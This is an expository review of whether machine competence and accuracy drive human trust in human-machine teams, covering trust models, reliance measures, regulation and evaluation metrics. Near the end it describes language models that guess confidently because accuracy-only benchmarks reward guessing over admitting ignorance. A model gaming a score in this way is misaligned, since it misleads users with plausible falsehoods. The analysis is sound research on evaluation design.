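# Machine competence and accuracy as grounds for trust in human-machine teams

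## The claim that competence drives trust, and the terms it uses

A human-machine team is one or more people and a machine that share a task and depend on each other's work. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside an image classifier and a building crew with a robot that carries its materials. Someone has to decide how much of the work to leave to the machine, and leaving it too much or too little leads to financial losses and sometimes deaths. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system failed; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

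Researchers explain such decisions largely by trust, and they explain trust largely by how well the machine does its job. Machine learning researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Together, these practices suggest that if a machine is made more accurate, people will trust it more, their trust will be justified, and the team will perform better. Any one of these three claims could be true even if the other two are false.

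### Two claims in one paragraph

Emaminejad and Akhavian (2021), in *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry*, reviewed 484 peer-reviewed papers on trust in AI and robots and on the use of AI in architecture, engineering and construction. They write that machine competence is "a leading driver of trust in human-machine teaming literature", citing Lee and See's review and two meta-analyses (statistical poolings of earlier studies), one of trust in robots by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) and one of trust in automation by Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016). They also call accuracy "a gold standard of machine learning models", a phrase they take from Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, and say it contributes to a system's trustworthiness.

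The two sentences are about different things, although they are so close together that they read as one thought. The claim about competence is about what changes people's attitude to a machine, while the claim about accuracy is about a property of systems. Even if both are true, people may not trust accurate machines, because they may never learn how accurate a machine is or may care more about something else.

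The phrase "a leading driver" also allows for other drivers. Elsewhere in the review, Emaminejad and Akhavian suggest that transparency may be the most important factor in industry, because outside companies often build the systems that workers have to use. Of the papers they collected, 66 dealt with performance and robustness and 143 with transparency and interpretability, though these counts measure only what researchers chose to study.

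Some researchers have made a stronger claim, proposing performance trust as the "primary driver" of trust in AI, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines performance trust as the trust that a system is capable and reliable, and distinguishes it from moral trust, the trust that it is sincere and ethical. Everett and colleagues think the emphasis on performance trust suited early systems with limited functions better than it suits current ones.

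### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, adopts this definition. Emaminejad and Akhavian quote it too, but they also quote Hancock and colleagues, who define trust as reliance on others with influence not to act against one's well-being. So two of the three works behind the claim that competence drives trust define trust differently. An attitude is a state of mind, while most of this literature treats reliance as something a person does, so evidence that competence raises one does not by itself show that it raises the other.

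Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" for AI systems at all. They argue that trust between people depends on good will and commitments, which AI systems lack, so people can only rely on these systems, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply is enough for the claim that competence drives trust, because that claim is about how people do regard machines.

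Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Competence, a machine's ability to do its task, is an obvious candidate for one of those properties. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of the same properties. That judgement may be wrong, since users can suspect a safe and reliable system or think highly of one that does not merit it. Everett and colleagues note that even a system's accuracy looks different to different observers.

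Questionnaires that measure trust can blur these distinctions. Everett and colleagues observe that the usual scales include questions about whether people trust a system and also whether it is, for example, reliable, which is a judgement of competence. If a researcher combines the answers into one trust score and then finds that perceived competence predicts it, part of the correlation comes from counting the same judgement twice. This does not refute the claim that competence drives trust, but it is a reason to give more weight to experiments that vary the machine's actual performance.

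### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the machine's output or handing it the task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. One is the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the machine's advice. The other is the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice when answers are on a continuous scale.

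Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r² ≈ 0.18).

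Appropriate reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition of a term that the literature has not defined clearly. Researchers use the idea to judge whether a person was right to accept a particular output, which neither the attitude nor the behaviour shows.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices in online used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant had advice from an AI model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another group, which had the fullest display, also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with an explanation for each. Each cell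 in the table shows percentages of all decisions in each group, with the verdict-only group on the left and the fullest-display group on the right.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Appropriate reliance: 50.8 / 58.0 | Under-reliance: 24.2 / 17.0 |
| **Machine is wrong** | Over-reliance: 14.1 / 16.1 | Appropriate reliance: 10.9 / 8.9 |

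People who saw the verdict alone decided correctly 61.8% of the time, though they would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. The fullest display raised accuracy to 66.9%. Participants who saw it accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, against 67.8% with the verdict alone) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, against 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across their four versions of the display in how people treated wrong advice, and no sign that the richer versions helped people tell good advice from bad.

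A short formula shows why the score rose anyway. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *x* the share of its correct outputs that the person accepts, and *y* the share of its wrong outputs that the person rejects. In a task with two possible answers, where rejecting a wrong output means giving the right one,

team accuracy = *a*·*x* + (1 − *a*)·*y*.

For the group that saw only the verdict, this gives 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 0.618. With *a* at 0.75, accepting correct outputs counts three times as much as rejecting wrong ones, so the team's accuracy improves if the person's acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs rise by the same amount. A person who accepts every output without checking has *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which makes the team exactly as accurate as the machine.

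It seems odd to credit that person with appropriate reliance on three decisions out of four, so a stricter definition requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used the broad definition and ten the strict one. Researchers who apply the strict definition record the person's answer before the advice appears, then count only the cases in which either the person or the machine, but not both, was right at the outset. The list of outcomes in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates that when the two agree from the start, there is no change of mind from which to infer reliance.

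The reported rate of over-reliance depends heavily on how a study defines the term. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, defined it as giving up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI, which happened in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started out right. In the used-car experiment, participants who saw the verdict alone accepted about 56% of the wrong advice, but many of them may have misjudged the price without any help. Even apart from differences in tasks and systems, figures from studies that count over-reliance differently are not directly comparable.

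### What accuracy counts

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. Suppose a building crew photographs 1,000 concrete panels, 50 of which are cracked, and uses a system to find the cracked ones. The cracked panels are the "positive" cases, and the sound panels are the "negative" cases. A system that labels every panel negative is right about 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95% even though it finds none of the cracked panels.

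Two other measures show the failure. Recall, the share of actual positives that a system finds, is 0 out of 50. Precision, the share of a system's positive outputs that are correct, is undefined because this system has no positive outputs.

Another system flags 100 of the same panels, 40 of them cracked. It misses 10 cracks and raises 60 false alarms, so it is right about 930 panels. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 40%, and its accuracy is 93%, two points lower than that of the system that finds nothing. Whether finding 40 cracks justifies 60 needless inspections depends on the consequences of missing a crack, which accuracy does not measure. Users seem to take this into account. Emaminejad and Akhavian cite Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), who found that people deciding whether a classifier was good enough tended to give recall more weight than precision, though the balance varied with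 the application.

Accuracy also depends on the cases as much as on the system. If 500 of the 1,000 panels had been cracked, the same system that labels everything sound would have scored 50%. This is one reason to distinguish stated accuracy from observed accuracy. Stated accuracy is the figure users are told, usually from test data, and observed accuracy is what they see for themselves on the job. The two can also differ by chance. A crew that checks ten panels at random has about a 60% chance of finding no cracks, and would then see this system get all ten right.

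Many systems attach a confidence to each output. Confidence calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 90% of the outputs with a confidence of 90% are correct. A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If the system that labels every panel sound gives each label a confidence of 95%, its calibration on these 1,000 panels is perfect, but its recall is still zero. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. A crew that relied on this system to find cracks would have badly calibrated trust, even though the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

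### Three questions for the evidence

To test whether competence raises trust, researchers have to vary how well a machine performs, or how well people believe it performs, and measure trust as an attitude, separately from behaviour.

Whether accuracy shows that a machine deserves trust depends on which cases the machine gets wrong, the consequences of those errors, and what else people need from it. A survey of users cannot settle this, because everyone on a building site might trust a system that fails to find cracks.

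A more accurate machine does not necessarily make a better team. The team is judged by its joint result, which depends on more than the machine's accuracy and how much people rely on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is right in two cases out of three and people who accept two thirds of its recommendations. Depending on which recommendations they accept, the team's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The National Academies note from several experiments that well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good result either. If a person and a machine tend to fail on the same cases, the person may know exactly when to doubt the machine and still have no better answer.

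## Why theories of trust put competence first

The claim that competence drives trust in machines comes from theories of trust between people, which treated competence as one ground among several. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) lists the causes of trust given in 23 earlier works. Twelve of the entries include ability, competence or expertise, and two include only benevolence. Researchers put competence first when they began to apply these theories to machines.

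### Trust between people

Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them.

In their model, people begin with a general propensity to trust, which matters most when they know nothing about the other party. As they learn more, they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive, and integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. These judgements and the initial propensity determine how much people trust the other party. They take a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation.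 The outcome changes their view of the other party, which affects their next decision.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate the model with an employee deciding whether to tell a possible mentor about past mistakes. A mentor who is excellent at the job and honest, but has no attachment to the employee, might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who does not know what to share with whom could seriously harm the employee's career. So the lack of any one of the three qualities can undermine trust. However, Mayer and colleagues do not treat all three as strict conditions. They think an employee might trust a manager of doubtful integrity who has repeatedly done them favours, and they leave open how low each quality can fall before trust fails.

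Ability is also narrower in this model than "competence" suggests. A firm may trust a gifted analyst with technical work but not with a first call to an important customer. Predictable behavior is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but they still keep such news to themselves.

### From people to machines

Muir, who studied how operators supervise automated industrial processes, applied a different model to machines in papers of 1987 and 1994. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) had developed it for close relationships, especially romantic ones. They argued that trust rests first on predictability, being able to anticipate what a partner will do; then on dependability, a judgement that the partner behaves consistently; and finally on faith, a general conviction that one can rely on the partner. Muir expected trust in machines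 to grow in the same order, with the later stages building on observed behaviour.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which operators' ratings of trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This directly supports putting competence first, but it links two opinions held by the same operators and does not by itself show that better performance produced more trust.

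Faith mattered most at the beginning, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. Lee and See suggest this happened because the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it work. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* repeated the pasteuriser task in two further experiments, one of them with engineering students like those in the original study. Both times dependability was the best predictor of trust at the outset, and predictability and faith became important later, which matches neither Muir's order nor its reverse.

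Lee and See propose that people can base trust on information about a machine's performance, process or purpose. In their account, whichever information is available first will matter first, so trust does not develop in fixed stages. Performance covers what the machine does and has done, including its reliability and ability. Process covers how it works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. Lee and See roughly match these bases with the older terms.

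| Model | What the other party does | How it does it | Why it does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Muir | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Lee and See | Performance | Process | Purpose |

People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who sees a controller perform well may infer that its algorithms are sound, and one who knows what the designers intended may guess how it will perform. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes. They also argue that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with only one, citing research which found that trust based on understanding a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. On their account, users may trust a machine solely for its good record, but they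 are more likely to lose that trust than if it had other bases too.

### How trust guides reliance

In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust helps form an intention to use the machine, and that intention may or may not lead to reliance. They define trust as an attitude, rather than as a willingness to act as Mayer and colleagues do, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend to do. Including intention in the definition would mix up the effects of trust with those of workload and self-confidence.

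Operators who trust themselves more than the machine tend to keep manual control, and their self-confidence can outweigh a fair comparison of abilities. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) that modelled the automation on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

Reliance in turn affects trust. People who distrust a machine do not use it, so they learn little about what it can do. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because an operator running the pump by hand cannot see how the controller would have run it. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore diverge until one leaves everything to the controller and the other never switches it on, even though the controller is equally competent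 in both cases.

Even people who use a machine regularly may follow its competence only roughly. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce small differences in trust. Trust has low specificity when people trust all of a system's functions equally or do not adjust their trust as conditions change. In these cases, improving one function of a system may not change how much people trust it.

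### Why competence came first for machines

In Lee and See's view, loyalty, benevolence and shared values are the most central elements of trust between people, and all three depend on intentions. The automation they reviewed had no intentions, so they used those of its designers instead. But the designers of a pump controller want the same thing as its operator, a pump that runs properly. The National Academies point out that most research on trust in teams, automation and AI assumes a shared goal. Under that assumption, motives give people little reason to trust one machine more than another, so differences in ability matter more. Everett and colleagues emphasise the limited functions of early systems, which were another reason to focus on ability.

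Performance is also the easiest of Lee and See's three bases to study. An experimenter can make a simulated controller fail at a chosen time and record what happens to trust, whereas operators have to infer the controller's purpose or read about it. This convenience can bias the results, because an experiment that varies only performance may show a strong effect on trust without showing how much a change of purpose would have mattered. When Lee and Moray (1992) asked operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust on separate scales, changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in ratings of performance than in ratings of process or purpose.

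The outcomes researchers choose to study also favour competence. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on research about human collaborators, in which perceived competence mainly determines whether people delegate tasks or accept a partner's work, while perceived benevolence and integrity affect whether they share information. Studies of automation have mostly looked at delegation and acceptance. According to the National Academies, many of them define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. If the same pattern holds for machines, researchers who measured what people were willing to tell a system would find competence less dominant.

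The assumption of a shared goal is most doubtful for systems that act on their own in changing conditions. The National Academies describe military settings where an AI system has a broader range of information than the people working with it. The system may then act in ways that conflict with their goals, and people may distrust it even though it performs well. Lee and See's definition allows for this, since it concerns whether an agent will help achieve the *person's* goals, which a machine may not do even if it is very good at its task.

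### Performance trust and moral trust

Malle and Ullman (2021) studied how ordinary people use words connected with trust. Wood (2026) recounts in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the words fell into four groups: reliable and capable, which belong to performance trust, and sincere and ethical, which belong to moral trust. People tend to think of performance when asked about a machine, and usually think of both performance and morality when asked about another person. Malle and Ullman built a questionnaire that lets researchers measure the four groups separately.

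Wood shows why one overall trust score can mislead. Suppose one weapon system finds and hits enemy vehicles very reliably but ignores nearby civilians. Another strikes less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. The first system scores higher on performance trust and lower on moral trust, and averaging the scores would hide this difference, which is what a commander most needs to know. Trust also depends on the users' task. Soldiers fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would distrust.

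The claim that competence drives trust is informative only if "competence" has a narrow meaning, such as how well a system performs a task specified in advance. If the word covers everything people want from a machine, the claim is hardly surprising. A defender who replies that holding fire is part of the job, and that the restrained system is therefore the more competent one, risks using the word in this broader sense.

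Researchers disagree about whether reliability is a matter of competence or character. Mayer and colleagues treat an unreliable person as lacking integrity. Lee and See class reliability as performance, as do Malle and Ullman. Tom Gaines and Amanda Mercier of the US Army's 1st Special Forces Command, writing for the Modern War Institute, adapt a popular framework of competence, character and caring to human-machine teams and discuss a machine's reliability under character. Researchers who count reliability as competence will find that competence explains more of people's trust than do those who count it as character.

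In Everett and colleagues' account, moral trust in a machine depends on whether people treat it as a moral agent and judge it accordingly, so the machine need not have morals. They think sincerity in particular has become more relevant with chatbots, which have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements. Whether such judgements change trust when a system's accuracy stays the same has to be tested by experiment.

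### Why engineers cannot build trust into a machine

Everett and colleagues argue in *Nature Reviews Psychology* that trust comes from the impressions people form of a system, so nobody can program it the way engineers can make a system safe and reliable. Many developers and regulators nonetheless treat trustworthiness as something to engineer. People judge one another's competence and character quickly and from slight cues, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI systems by the same process when they treat them as social partners.

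Lee and See had already described trust as more than a calculation from evidence. In their account, people sometimes analyse what they know about a machine, but they also judge it by the category it seems to belong to or by what others tell them, and emotion influences trust more than analysis does. They cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) on warning systems. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect, even though the system's performance hadn't changed.

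The link between accuracy and trust therefore depends on what people notice or hear, though it may still be strong. Everett and colleagues expect that building trustworthy systems will usually increase trust, but their argument implies that no one should assume the increase without measuring it. The same applies to other features that developers hope will increase trust. For instance, making a system's workings easier to interpret has raised trust in some studies and not in others.

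### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers would object to most of this vocabulary. They say that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because machines lack good will and commitments. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense".

Mayer and colleagues make a similar distinction. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to whom the farmer becomes vulnerable. If the farmer comes to think that weather forecasts are more accurate, planting seems more or less risky, but the farmer still does not trust the weather. If AI systems are like the weather, competence comes first for an uninteresting reason. People who rely on such a system need to know whether it will work, as they would with a chair, and have no reason to ask whether it is sincere.

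But Mayer and colleagues' definition applies to any party that people *perceive* as acting with a will of its own, and many people perceive AI systems that way. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people apply social rules to machines and see personalities in computers, and a preprint whose participants thought AI could have good intentions. People's judgements about a system's intentions can affect their trust even if the system has no intentions.

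People do not treat machines exactly as they treat each other. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and decided when to hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined. But only those who believed they had a human partner considered how trustworthy they themselves seemed to others, and trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when the partner was a machine. Lee and See suggest that operators may feel solely responsible for the result when they work with automation but share the responsibility when they work with a person.

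Some critics argue that calling AI trustworthy shifts attention from the developers to the system, as if the system could be held responsible for the harm it causes. Evidence that people do see machines as agents does not remove this concern, and arguably makes it more pressing.

### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes a way to treat AI systems as partners while keeping people responsible for them. He writes about autonomous, opaque systems used where mistakes kill people, especially in war. He suggests that people who work with these systems should think of themselves as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog can be trained and is often reliable, but nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, and it sometimes disobeys. The handler learns when the dog is likely to disobey and is responsible for what it does.

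Handlers would join the system's training before deployment. They would learn what data it trains on, see the mistakes it makes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to use it and would have to stop a strike they judged too dangerous to civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood thinks repeated testing under varied conditions can justify calling an opaque system capable and reliable. But he holds that trust in both animals and machines often has more to do with familiarity than with transparency or technical knowledge. He observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why the animals behave as they do.

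The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Wood concedes that owners are not always as good at predicting their pets' behaviour, so familiarity may increase trust without making it more accurate. Having handlers look for a system's failures during training should help, but he argues for this method and reports no trial of it.

Wood also notes limits to the comparison with dogs. One error in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once, and AI can fail for reasons such as bad training data or deliberate interference, whereas a dog might fail from fear. Handlers may also become too attached to a machine. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. He suggests pairing handlers with a particular AI program and installing it in a vehicle or robot only before deployment, so that they can lose the hardware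 without losing their partner.

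## How accuracy came to stand for trustworthiness in testing and regulation

Theories of trust put competence first but leave open how to measure it, and machine learning already had a measure in accuracy. Emaminejad and Akhavian describe ability, accuracy and competence as "similar concepts", citing Wing's essay among other works. But a test score measures a machine's performance on one set of cases under one scoring rule, while the people who deploy the machine need to know how it will perform on other cases. This difference is easy to miss because a machine that does its job well usually scores well on tests.

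### Why machine learning settled on accuracy

Developers usually set aside some of their labelled examples before training a system on the rest. They then run the system on the held-out examples and count how many outputs match the labels. Since the system has not seen these examples, it cannot score well just by memorising answers. The test produces a single number and is easy to repeat. Anyone can compare two systems by running both on the same examples.

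*Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (2021) credits much of machine learning's success to measuring accuracy. Once developers have a quantity to improve, training becomes an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. The computer usually minimises a "loss", a smoother measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers, and the developers report accuracy afterwards. Companies also use accuracy to show that their product is better than a competitor's.

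People who compare systems have limited money and attention, so they tend to prefer short summaries. HELM, a widely used collection of tests for language models, contains hundreds of evaluations, but in June 2025 the leaderboard listed first on its website covered five. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, gives this example and points out that developers also use such scores to choose their training data, architectures and algorithms. A popular test therefore influences the systems they build.

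### What Wing asked for besides accuracy

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, calls accuracy a gold standard but says that trustworthy AI requires researchers to explore trade-offs between accuracy and other properties. For example, they might accept a less accurate model because it is fairer.

Her list of properties starts with six that computer scientists already wanted from any trustworthy system: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI she adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and the ethical collection and use of data, and she expects the list to grow.

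Wing's definition of accuracy is also more demanding than a test score. She asks how well a system does on new data compared with the data its developers used to train and test it. A system that scores 95% on held-out scans but 80% in a hospital has an accuracy problem, in Wing's sense, that the test could not reveal.

Wing would like engineers to prove that AI systems have the properties they need, as they already do for some conventional software. This method, called formal verification, can show that a program behaves as specified for every input in a large domain. With a learned model, engineers would first have to specify the data it will receive after deployment. Wing asks how anyone could trust that specification, since it may rest on the same assumptions that went into the model. Held-out tests have a similar problem, because their results carry over to new cases only if those cases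 resemble the ones tested.

### Accuracy in official texts

Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy closely resemble Wing's. In 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published voluntary ethics guidelines that place accuracy under a requirement called "technical robustness and safety". *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) identifies four principles behind these guidelines and related work: respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and the prevention of harm. It derives six requirements from them, including "robustness and accuracy".

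The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they include validity and reliability, security and resilience, and accountability and transparency. Accuracy is part of validity and reliability, which together count as one of the seven characteristics.

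Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's summary of *Article 15* explains. The Act sets no minimum score. *Recital 74*, part of its preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

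Article 15 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Once Article 15 applies, organisations buying these systems will routinely have a stated accuracy figure, which may not match what they observe.

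*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, describes US defence policy as of March 2024. The policy's goal was trust, which the Department of Defense expected to follow once its systems met ethical principles that included being reliable but also equitable, traceable and governable. The article argues that testers cannot assess trustworthiness apart from the people who rely on a system, because a commander, a regulator and the public need different evidence. They also need to assess it repeatedly, because an AI system may improve or degrade after deployment.

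None of these texts treats accuracy as sufficient. It dominates in practice partly because testers already know how to measure it and can do so quickly when they have a long list of requirements and a deadline. Wing notes that nobody has yet formalised some of the other properties, such as transparency, and that doing so may be impossible.

### What a single figure leaves out

Overall accuracy is an average over different kinds of cases, weighted by how common each kind is in the test. Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly in 98% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. If 95% of the test photographs show daytime scenes, it scores 96.6%. A team that works only at night will get correct identifications from the same system 70% of the time.

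The Patriot, a US missile defence system, shows how much harm such a gap can do. In the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. *Developing AI Trust* reports that tests before the war had included a few live intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that no test had covered. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had learned in training to trust the system.

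A test can miss rare failures even when conditions stay the same. If a system mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, 500 test flights would have about a 95% chance of revealing no mistakes. Over 20,000 sorties, the system would make two such mistakes on average.

Averages can also hide unequal error rates between groups. If a tenth of job applicants belong to a minority, and a system misjudges 20% of them but only 2% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 96.2%. Wing cites reports of bias against Black people in risk assessment tools used by US courts, and against women in corporate recruiting tools.

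Equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee fairness. A lender's system could judge 90% of male applicants and 90% of female applicants correctly, but approve the other 10% of men for loans they cannot repay and refuse the other 10% of women loans they could repay. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* holds that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers are enough to establish fairness. Wing adds that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible, so developers have to choose between them.

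The consequences of an error matter as well as its frequency, as with the cracked concrete panels. The *Nature* paper mentions lift capacity signs. Two systems might be equally accurate, each reading 98% of these signs correctly, but if the first understates the limit when it errs and the second overstates it, only the second endangers passengers.

Ordinary tests measure how often a system fails on inputs that were not chosen to make it fail, but an attacker chooses inputs for that purpose. If one input in 10,000 fools a system, a random test will put its accuracy at about 99.99%, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Wing gives the examples of graffiti that stopped a classifier from recognising a stop sign and added noise that made another classify a harmless skin lesion as malignant. To rule out such attacks, engineers would have to show that the output stays correct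 under every change of a given kind, such as any rotation or darkening of an image. Article 15 covers these "adversarial examples" under cybersecurity.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a system was in its wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. In mid-2025, all reported accuracies were below 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70%. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 20% of the time has a calibration error of 70 percentage points. Anyone who used its confidence to decide which answers to check would check very few.

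The system that labelled every concrete panel sound was well calibrated but useless. A model may also be accurate but badly calibrated. In an example from the *Nature* paper, a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links accuracy scoring to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a random guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of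 being right but still earns more on average than "I don't know".

Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. Guessing earns

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise this threshold to 75% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues returned to the argument in the *Nature* paper, which compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows each model's results as percentages of all questions, and the scores it would get under different penalties. The last row shows a system that always answers "I don't know".

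| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from its willingness to guess, not from greater knowledge.

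Accuracy scoring can also lead developers who want to climb a leaderboard to reject an improvement. In February 2026 the researchers asked four leading models to answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether their two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system abstained. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61% and OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, both models' scores improved, Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

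Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade conversations, and its instructions may lead them to score "I don't know" lower than a reasonable answer that contains factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older tests, including GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Developers have also used GSM8K to train models, rewarding only responses that give the expected number, so the scoring rule directly shapes the models' behaviour.

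These findings show that accuracy scoring creates an incentive to guess, but they do not measure how many hallucinations it causes. OpenAI says evaluations do not directly cause them. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least a fifth of such facts wrong. Better scoring would encourage a model to answer "I don't know" when asked for these birthdays, but would not teach it the dates.

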